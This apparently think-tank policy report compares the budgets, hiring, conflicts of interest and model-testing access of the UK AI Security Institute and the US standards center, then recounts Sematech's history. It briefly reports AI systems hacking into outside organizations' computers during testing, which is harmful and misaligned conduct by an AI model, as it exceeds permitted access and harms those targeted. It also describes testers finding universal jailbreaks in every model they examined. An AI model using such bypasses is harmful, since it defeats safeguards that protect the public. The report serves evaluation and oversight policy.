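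IFP adds 10 percent to the cost of staff for other overheads. It then adds 10 percent of that total for contractors and grants and 8 percent for computing. In the $84 million budget IFP thinks the center needs, these additions come to roughly $7 million for contractors and grants and $6 million for computing.

The UK institute gets much of its computing power from other parts of government. Its staff have priority access to the national AI Research Resource and a supercomputer program, which together represent more than £1.5 billion of investment. That is 25 times the institute's annual budget, so comparing budgets alone understates the computing power available to its staff.

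Government institutes may need large budgets to test AI models well. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Testers normally limit how much computing a model can use on a task. A model that reaches the limit is marked as failing, even if it would have succeeded with a higher one. The institute wanted readers of cyber-risk results to ask how much computing the test allowed, because a misleadingly low score could affect a decision about whether to release the model.

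The Zero Energy test shows how large this effect can be. The fastest successful run took slightly more than five hours. If the staff had stopped every run after five hours, both of OpenAI's new models would have scored zero, and the institute might have told the Prime Minister that its hardest range was still unsolved.

But computing was a small part of that test's cost. At the median price, a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000, far less than the salaries of the people who built the range. Costs rise when testers have to repeat the runs across many models, tasks and settings. They also rise when a model keeps doing better with more computing, because testers then don't know how much to use.

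Staff time could also cost more than IFP expects. Its costing assumes that the center can do most of the engineering early, because a set of tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". But AI beat the Zero Energy test sooner than the UK institute had predicted, which is evidence against this. If tests become outdated this quickly, the people who build them can't move on to other work after finishing the first set.

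The UK's AI Security Institute funds outside researchers too, and lists more than £15 million in grants to them. One scheme, a £5 million Challenge Fund which the UK government announced for work on AI security, offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund with outside partners that it says had reached £27 million by February 2026. Grants let the institute use researchers who would never join the civil service, but they are less useful for secret work or for tests that require access to a model before its release.

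### What the US center would need

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the center. It talked to organizations that evaluate AI models, looked at the staffing of the UK institute and similar bodies, and worked out how many people each of the center's tasks would require.

The "limited" version costs $26 million a year, close to what the White House requested for 2027. It would run basic evaluations for weapons and cyber risks, check foreign models for propaganda and hidden backdoors, write baseline standards, and meet with industry twice a year. Its staff would have little time for the intelligence agencies and none for protecting American developers' secrets from theft.

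The "equipped" version, at $84 million, could do everything the administration has asked of the center. Developing tests and standards would take the largest share, $24.6 million. Another $13.7 million would go to running the tests and following AI progress, $10.2 million to sharing findings and representing the country on international standards, and $3.5 million to bringing AI experts into government. The rest would cover support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. The total is about the price of one F-35 fighter, and slightly more than the UK institute's planned £60 million.

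IFP is not neutral, since it signed the letter asking Congress for more money. Its model also uses one salary for all staff, which IFP admits overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. But Obernolte's estimate is similar, and the British government already spends that much. It is hard to find anyone who argues that $10 million is enough. Even Kratsios, who wanted the center to concentrate on standards, told Obernolte that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

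The center could also get money from sources other than Congress. NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories' core work, and IFP estimates that roughly 70 percent of it is flexible, so NIST's leaders could give the center several times its current budget by taking money from other research. The Commerce Department has a smaller fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the center to run evaluations for them.

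### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

A good AI researcher can earn many times a government salary. The New York Times found that several of the UK institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars to work there. Both governments have looked for ways around their pay and hiring rules, and the British have gone further.

The UK institute keeps the civil service pay scale but adds to it. According to AISI's recruitment page, *Careers*, a technical salary consists of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The employer also contributes 28.97 percent of the base salary to a pension. Below the most senior posts, total pay goes up to £145,000 (about $194,000), almost exactly the top of the ordinary American scale. The UK institute's advantage seems to come more from how many people it can afford to hire than from what it can offer each one.

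The institute has also simplified recruitment. An applicant for a technical job sends a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills tests, and has two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. Interviewers don't expect the rehearsed, set-format answers that civil service panels often want. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who came to London after Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco.

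Not every job at the institute needs security clearance. The standard level usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. The institute can therefore hire a foreign expert much sooner than it can show that person the most sensitive intelligence.

Most professional staff in the US government are on the General Schedule, a pay scale whose top grade is GS-15. IFP thinks the center's scientists need to be at that grade or above. To pay more, NIST can use a small class of senior scientific posts, or the "excepted service", which lies outside the normal competitive hiring rules. It can also borrow staff temporarily from places such as universities under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or from other federal agencies, which can continue to pay them. IFP considers borrowing a stopgap that would not be enough even for the limited version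 of the center.

Outside money could also pay for fellows. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could support the agency's work, including large fellowship programs. Fellows' pay would then not depend on the federal pay scale or congressional appropriations, but a fellow whose salary came from an AI company would have a conflict of interest when testing that company's model.

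Few people in either country expect these experts to stay for a whole career. Kratsios wants the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry or a university. Some of the UK institute's staff use the same phrase. Staff can also join the UK institute on secondment from another employer or on consulting contracts. DSIT has an Expert Exchange Programme and a new team that looks for AI talent, according to its annual report (DSIT, 2026). The UK and Australian institutes have agreed to exchange staff (ITPro, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*).

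Short staff stays keep an institute's knowledge up to date, which matters in a field where a two-year-old skill may be obsolete. They also require constant recruitment. The UK institute listed Geoffrey Irving as its chief scientist in June 2026, and its careers page now describes him as its former chief scientist.

DSIT reports that the UK institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. The New York Times put the institute's total staff at roughly 100, which is probably too low if DSIT's count is right, since the institute also employs policy and operations staff. Neither NIST nor Congress seems to publish a headcount for the US center. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many people, which would put the center at around 30 if the comparison is between technical staff. $10 million would also pay for about that many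 people.

### Who leads them

The UK institute's leaders come from AI companies, universities, finance and the intelligence services. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became vice-chair on 23 September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Adam Beaumont, the interim director in the first half of 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

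The US center has had a much worse year. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Chris Fall took over but resigned after a few months, and nobody has replaced him permanently. In November, the head of NIST was acting as the center's director while also running NIST, which has a budget of $1.85 billion. ABC News reported that other staff had left as well.

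Job insecurity probably hurts recruitment more than the salaries do. A researcher who gives up a few million dollars to work in government for a while wants to know that the work will matter and the job will last. Burns's removal suggested that an appointee could lose the post within a week for having worked at the wrong company, and most people qualified to run the center have worked at one of a few companies.

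### Conflicts of interest

Staff who come from AI companies may own shares in them, have friends there, or hope to return. Any of these could make a tester too lenient with a former employer or too harsh with its rivals.

Hogarth's case shows how a government can handle conflicts of interest arising from shares. When he took over the taskforce in June 2023, he had stakes in four companies within its scope: Anthropic, in which he was an early investor, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out his agreement with the department's top official. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He sold the shares at their value when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise, including one caused by the taskforce's work.

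That rule turned out to be expensive, because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth told The New York Times that the decision was not at all trivial because he had a mortgage.

He remained a partner in the investment firm Plural. He agreed not to take part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, or in government purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information. These safeguards are weaker than selling the shares, because outsiders can check a sale more easily than what someone says to business partners. The department was also slow to disclose them. When a House of Lords committee asked about them in 2023, the department's top official, Munby (2023), replied with a summary and withheld the signed agreement as commercially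 sensitive.

Future employers are a harder problem. Munby said taskforce appointees would be subject to the standard "business appointment rules", which require former officials to get clearance for certain outside jobs. But the rules can't remove the temptation to impress a future employer while still in government. Rules strict enough to stop people returning to industry would put off many of the people a tour of duty is meant to attract.

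Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, prompted a row in 2026 when he took a senior job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) inquiries, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan. She asked how ARIA would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone step out of the room. Clifford did not work for the UK institute, but its staff could easily end up in a similar position.

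The usual defence of hiring from AI companies is that nobody else has the skills. IFP points out that competition keeps much of what the companies know about their models secret, and that what is public circulates mainly among experts. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute, argued for independent checks by saying that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework", but the people able to do those checks have often contributed to the companies' earlier work.

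This is a good argument for hiring former company researchers, though not for letting them keep their shares. It is also somewhat overstated, since Davies came from a university, Beaumont came from an intelligence agency, and Chris Summerfield, a research director at the UK institute, has an Oxford background. The institute's record doesn't suggest much favoritism, as its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's. The public can't check whether they were equally tough in the work they keep private.

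Safeguards for individuals don't help when a company gives something to the government itself. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks early and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government is putting in £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million, mostly in model credits, which are prepaid rights to use a company's AI.

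According to the government's description of the lab, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will provide its biology models and expertise.

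Credits are worth less to the lab than cash because it can't use them to pay biologists or spend Anthropic's credits on a rival's model. Supplying them also probably costs the companies less than the stated value. But up to two-thirds of the lab's announced resources will come from two companies as credits, which tie its work to their products. If its scientists build their methods around those models, the government will have to persuade the companies to donate more credits or start paying for them.

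The lab's structure reduces the conflict. It will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, and it will work on defending against disease. The UK institute, not the lab, will continue to judge whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are safe. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which would make the lab less dependent on the two companies.

The separation is less complete at the level of ministers. They announced the credits together with the institute's extra £120 million, and HM Treasury presented the companies' support as "a vote of confidence" in Britain. Clifford praised the plan on Anthropic's behalf (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). If the institute's testers found that one of the donors' models made biological weapons easier to produce, ministers would have to decide how hard to press a company whose gift they had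 just celebrated. The argument about scarce skills also applies to models, since a lab that wants to use the best ones has to get them from the few companies that make them. But the government could buy access, as other customers do, without owing the companies anything beyond payment.

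## Access to companies' models and the release of findings

A government that bought access as an ordinary customer would get the finished product, with its safeguards on, at the same time as everyone else. To test a closed model earlier or more thoroughly, an institute needs the developer's cooperation, which it usually gets through a voluntary agreement. The evaluation then goes through several stages, and somebody can refuse or delay at each.

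| Stage | Who can refuse or delay |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The developer or the government |
| Kind of access | The developer, by offering only the public version or keeping documents back |
| Testing window | The developer, by handing over the model late; the government, by asking for a later launch |
| Report to the developer | The institute, by keeping secret details back; the developer, by not fixing what the testers found |
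| Briefing in government | Officials above the institute, who can ignore the findings |
| Publication | Ministers or the White House, and the developer if its agreement gives it a say |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through most of these stages in the summer of 2026. British testers found weaknesses in it, and American officials delayed its release.

### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made their agreements with the US center in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The center has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models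 that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The announcement disappeared from the government's website within a week. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on 11 May, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link led to an error page and later to the center's homepage. The Commerce Department and the White House did not explain why. The testing seems to have continued, since two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that summer that the center was still evaluating frontier models.

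Even while it was online, NIST's announcement omitted the terms that matter most to outsiders: how much notice a company must give before a launch, how long the testers can keep a model, and whether the company can stop them from publishing.

By February 2024, the UK institute had begun testing models before their release. According to the UK AI Security Institute's list of announcements, it extended its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 under a memorandum of understanding on research, and two months later it started a partnership with ElevenLabs on the security of voice AI. None of these arrangements obliges a developer to give the institute its next model. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without testing by the institute.

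Developers made a broader promise in voluntary commitments from the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, agreeing to share with "trusted actors" some of what they could not safely publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes the clause, which gives companies' "respective home governments" as an example of such actors. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the American one. Britain can also ask to be treated as a trusted actor, but the clause gives it a weaker claim.

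### What the testers get

The simplest kind of access is the public interface, which shows testers what an ordinary user could get from the model. But if the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether it is incapable of answering or its safeguards blocked the answer. To find out, the tester needs a version with the safeguards weakened or removed. NIST says developers "frequently" give the US center such versions, which implies that they sometimes don't.

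Testers learn different things from the two kinds of access, and a test of chemistry knowledge shows why both are useful. The US center and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. A model can therefore have both weak safeguards and limited knowledge, and a tester who measured only one could badly misjudge the danger.

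A third kind of access is to internal documents, which can show how a company trained a model, what its own tests found and how it watches for misuse. Without them, testers who break a safeguard may not learn why it failed. The UK institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, though outsiders can't see how far this extends.

Some tests also need a secure building. The May agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. This lets a government weapons expert use classified knowledge to judge a model's answer. It probably limits what the developer learns, because the expert can't explain the judgment to engineers who lack security clearance.

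Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 avoid most of this negotiation, and anyone who runs one on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

### The testing window

Developers keep changing a model until they release it, so an early version given to testers may behave differently from the final product. Testing a later version gives more accurate results, but the launch may be only days away, which leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find. In August 2026, US officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

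Governments can also lengthen the window before a model's broad release. After OpenAI showed the US government its plans for GPT-5.6, the government asked it to limit the launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had told officials about. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for customers who had expected an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July, about 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

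That delay took place while officials were still working out a formal procedure. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave them 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access. It works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". It does so on the basis of classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
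2. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, mainly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports usually describe them simply as the period before the model's release. An early draft had a 90-day window. According to Lawfare, the White House canceled the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, and Trump signed the version with the 30-day window 12 days later.

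The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the framework. The Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, is only consulted. Some officials complained that this gave work the US center was already doing to a new group, though Transformer reports that the center is expected to play a "crucial" role.

Officials finished the framework by the deadline but have not published it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended the secrecy, saying the administration did not have to share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

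Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. According to Axios, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither clearly. It would have the government keep the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access during the review, and log who uses them. Several officials would conduct the review instead of a single agency. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to see the details. A smaller developer therefore can't easily find out what would happen if its next model were unusually good at hacking.

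Several outsiders have tried to get the text. A group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House in August to explain how it assesses models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, its legal authority and the names of the companies taking part, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

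### Whether this is licensing

The framework is not legally a licensing system, since the order expressly states that it creates no requirement for a license, permit or advance clearance. The argument that it amounts to licensing depends on what happens to companies that refuse.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the framework voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications", and pointed to the NSA's classified tests and the review window that the government would manage. While the order was being drafted, Lawfare described a similar worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing.

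The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models ten days after the signing. To get them back, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models, among other conditions, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner argues that OpenAI must have taken note, and that a request is voluntary "in name only" when the government has just punished a competitor. Conner's think tank is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

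The main legal reply is that the government couldn't enforce such a system. Just Security argues that compulsory permits would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose them without it. That may be right, but a court can only rule if someone sues, and a developer that wants to launch next week has little reason to spend months in litigation when it could accept a 12-day delay.

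Two cases from one summer show that a developer can't assume it can refuse without consequences, but they are not enough to show that every American frontier model now needs permission. In one respect the arrangement is worse for companies than a licensing law, which would normally set out the criteria, the deadline and how to appeal.

### Reporting to developers and officials

Testers normally tell the developer what they found before telling the public, so that it can fix any problems first. The US center reported the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI in this way. But the developer decides what to change, and NIST calls the fixes that result from its agreements "voluntary product improvements".

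There is some evidence that safeguards improve under this kind of testing. The UK institute's staff look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The institute isn't responsible for all of the improvement, because developers also test their own models and learn from other outsiders. Its staff still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

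The findings also go to other parts of government. In the US, the center runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who follow AI's risks to national security and comment on the evaluations. In Britain, the Zero Energy results reached the Prime Minister directly.

### What the UK institute publishes

The British public learns about the institute's findings in three ways. The institute publishes some tests of individual models, such as Zero Energy. Developers mention its work in their system cards, including the weaknesses its staff found in GPT-5.6. In December 2025, the institute also published the first Frontier AI Trends Report, which combined two years of test results from more than 30 models.

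The Trends Report gives a broad picture of how fast AI is improving:

| Area | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9 percent success in 2023 | About 50 percent |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | None completed | First one completed |
| Hour-long software tasks | Under 5 percent success two years earlier | Over 40 percent |

An expert-level task here is one that could require ten years of experience. The report also found that AI systems outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, and that the length of some cyber tasks they could do without human direction was doubling about every eight months.

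The numbers come from controlled tests, and the government did not present them as a forecast or an assessment of real-world risk. They also became outdated quickly. Less than a year after the report came out, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy.

Each of the three channels leaves something out. A developer writes its own system card, so it can choose which of the institute's findings to include and how to describe them. The institute writes the Trends Report itself, but the report combines results, which makes it harder to hold a company responsible for them. When the government announced the report, it said that protection "still varies across companies" but did not say whose was worst, which a business choosing between two models would have wanted to know.

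### What stopped in the US

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the US center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of them, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center could still test models and share the results with other agencies.

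The center still published some research after the halt, so ABC News overstated the change when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the center finished its work on the model on 8 July, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which is listed on the center's website, came out on 17 July. The center also helped produce DualChem in the autumn. On 24 November it released its draft guide to measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

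The center still publishes methods, and it has published at least one report on a Chinese model, so the halt seems to apply mainly to reports on American frontier models. Some information about American models still comes out, because the GLM-5.2 assessment compares that model with them. The center rated GLM-5.2's overall capabilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its hacking ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Both American models are older, and a reader would learn little from the comparison about what GPT-5.6 could do.

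In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). The center's list of tasks still includes foreign influence through these models.

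The administration has given no detailed public reason for the halt. The Journal linked it to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The order makes the NSA's cyber tests classified, which could explain why the center withholds similar results but doesn't explain the missing findings on censorship. If the pause was meant to last only until officials had built the new framework, it could have ended in August.

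The security argument applies less to the GLM-5.2 assessment than to a similar report on a closed American model. The center reported publicly that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. An attacker could use that information, but users can already get around the safeguards by running the model themselves, so the report gives attackers little extra help. A similar report on a closed American model could direct attackers to a weakness that the developer has not fixed yet.

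Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's public reports on DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He accepted that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, and he welcomed the NSA's expertise. He asked that the center be allowed to work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

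### Confidentiality and outside checks

The best argument for confidentiality is that developers can refuse to give an institute access to their models. An unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and a company that expects its model's weaknesses to be publicized may offer testers only the public version, or nothing. An institute that publishes everything could therefore learn little of importance. Confidentiality also protects the public. Criminals can use a description of a working jailbreak until the developer fixes the problem, and sometimes afterwards, because a similar method may work on another model.

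Tests can also lose their value if they are widely distributed. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn such tests, so the DualChem questions had to be ones no model had seen. Keeping the threshold for what counts as dangerous secret helps in a similar way, since a developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it.

When an evaluation is secret, however, outsiders have to trust two parties that have reasons to withhold the findings. The company wants to sell the model, and the institute wants the company to keep cooperating. If neither publishes, the public can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one, or failed and went on sale anyway. Other researchers also can't find the institute's mistakes, which could be serious because low-budget tests can make a model look much safer than it is.

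Jake Taylor, who set up the US center and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for public tests with results that people can interpret. He contrasts two kinds of news from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI system produced new mathematics with proofs that others could check independently, while systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked into outside organizations' computers during testing. He says AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and that private testing does little to close that gap for people outside the companies.

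Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. Conner imagines a White House that gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" and denies it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under an unpublished framework the public might not find out if it did.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for exploits that still work, test questions, and anything that reveals what intelligence agencies know. It is much weaker for basic facts about an evaluation: which model the institute tested, when, for how long, with what access, and whether the developer fixed the problems. Publishing those facts would let outsiders judge whether a test was thorough, while giving attackers almost no useful information.

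Waiting to publish findings until stricter safeguards are in place can settle part of the dispute over releasing them. The UK institute published the Zero Energy results once GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market with stricter safeguards, and OpenAI had been willing to take part in the test. This is only one case, and the NSA has more secrets to protect than the UK institute. But the case suggests that the American halt went further than necessary to keep companies' cooperation.

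Even with published findings, outsiders can't repeat tests on models they can't access. Staff at other governments' institutes are best placed to repeat such tests.

### Sharing across borders

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. Late that year they published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. When two teams examine the same model, each can catch what the other missed. The UK institute also opened an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with the Americans, and partnered with Inria, France's national institute for computer science.

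A larger group of governments cooperates through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members meet to compare how they test AI. Participants in a joint exercise in July 2025 worked on ways of testing AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. They looked at whether agents leak sensitive information, commit fraud or create cybersecurity threats. Comparing test methods is useful because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they give it different tools or instructions.

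Methods are easiest to share because the institutes own them. Sharing a closed model requires the developer's consent, and sharing results from it may too. Since August 2026, the US government may also have some control over sharing. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be "trusted partners". In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the White House framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently did not prevent OpenAI from giving the UK institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

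## Sematech: how industry and government split costs, control and results

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading producer of semiconductors. Two years later, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, set up a joint research organization called Sematech (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") to catch up in chip manufacturing. The Defense Department paid almost half the cost because American weapons depended on chips. A Pentagon task force had compared 25 chip products and processes and found Japanese companies ahead in 12 and American companies in five.

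Much of the evidence about Sematech comes from a series of reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. The first, *Federal Research* (1989), describes how Sematech started. The consortium built a factory in Austin, Texas, to try out manufacturing methods, but its by-laws kept it from selling chips. Members could still do any research on their own, and they kept competing with each other.

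### Who paid

Sematech's budget was about $200 million a year, of which the Defense Department gave about $100 million. The statute governing the grants, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, capped the combined share of federal, state and local government at half the cost of the research. An accountant had to certify the members' contributions before the department released a payment.

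Each member owed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, as the economists Irwin and Klenow explain in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). This formula was much harder on small companies:

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5 percent |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1 percent |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5 percent |

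Sematech defended the maximum on members' payments as a way to stop the largest companies from dominating. Every member had one vote on the board, regardless of how much it paid.

Members also promised full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A company that joined late owed back dues for every year since the founding, so it couldn't save money by waiting to see whether Sematech succeeded.

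The federal government indirectly paid some of industry's half of the budget, because some members were federal contractors and recovered part of their dues through their contracts. GAO suggested that Congress consider this when setting the subsidy, but later found that it wasn't a major problem.

### Who decided

The companies set the research program. Their executives sat on the board and on a technical advisory board, and Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the plans. The department handed oversight to DARPA, its advanced research agency, whose representative attended board meetings but had no vote.

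DARPA had the most influence before it made the first payment. It would not sign the May 1988 funding agreement until Sematech agreed to write a more detailed plan and spend at least 20 percent of its budget on outside research. After that, DARPA mostly advised. Sematech's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had improved the planning without micromanaging or pushing for more military research.

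Congress had also created an advisory council of officials and business leaders to review Sematech's goals. Almost two years later the council had never met, because the Defense Department had not put forward names for its seven industry seats. A Commerce Department official had nevertheless written the council's first annual report.

A former defense official told GAO that many earlier collaborations had failed because the government took the lead in setting their objectives. The chipmakers knew which manufacturing problems were costing them money and were paying half the cost of solving them.

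### How results reached the members

Results reached member companies mainly through the employees they lent to Sematech, typically for two years. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) reports that these employees made up 212 of Sematech's 336 managers and technical staff in March 1991. Sematech reimbursed the companies for their salaries. It also agreed not to hire them permanently without their employer's consent, because companies would not have sent their best engineers if they expected to lose them.

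GAO asked seven executives from member companies which way of transferring results worked best. Five chose the loaned staff, one chose workshops and seminars, and one chose written reports.

In an early example of sharing results, Sematech gave every member the blueprints and specifications for its Austin factory in November 1988 and held a three-day workshop for more than 200 people. It followed up with an 11-hour video and written answers to 194 questions. Six of the 14 members planned to copy the technology in their own factories.

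Sematech also developed a standard procedure for checking whether a new machine performed as promised, and a model for calculating the machine's full cost, including the cost of running it and of the chips it spoiled. According to GAO's July 1992 briefing report, *Federal Research*, at least eight members adopted the cost model and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software.

Sematech also paid suppliers to improve their machines. By April 1992 it had announced 51 contracts, most of them for developing new equipment or improving existing models. Suppliers could test their machines in the Austin factory, which helped because most could not afford a clean room of their own. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once because its customers had all asked for different changes. A Sematech team ranked the requests, and the ten most important became the standard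 version. This cut nine months from the development time.

Members didn't share everything. AT&T lent Sematech the technology for making one of its memory chips but considered it proprietary, so Sematech could not give the other members the detailed process data. Sematech stopped trying to improve its output of that chip, since the others would have gained nothing. But when members did compare notes, they found that many of them had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems.

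### Free riders and head starts

Any consortium that helps a whole industry has a free-rider problem. If outsiders get the same benefits as members, companies have little reason to pay dues. Sematech first dealt with this by giving members results before anyone else:

| | Original rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | Only members could buy it for the first year | Members could order and receive it first |
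| Sematech's own knowledge | Licensed only to members for two years, then to other US firms for a nominal royalty | Sematech dropped the two-year rule |

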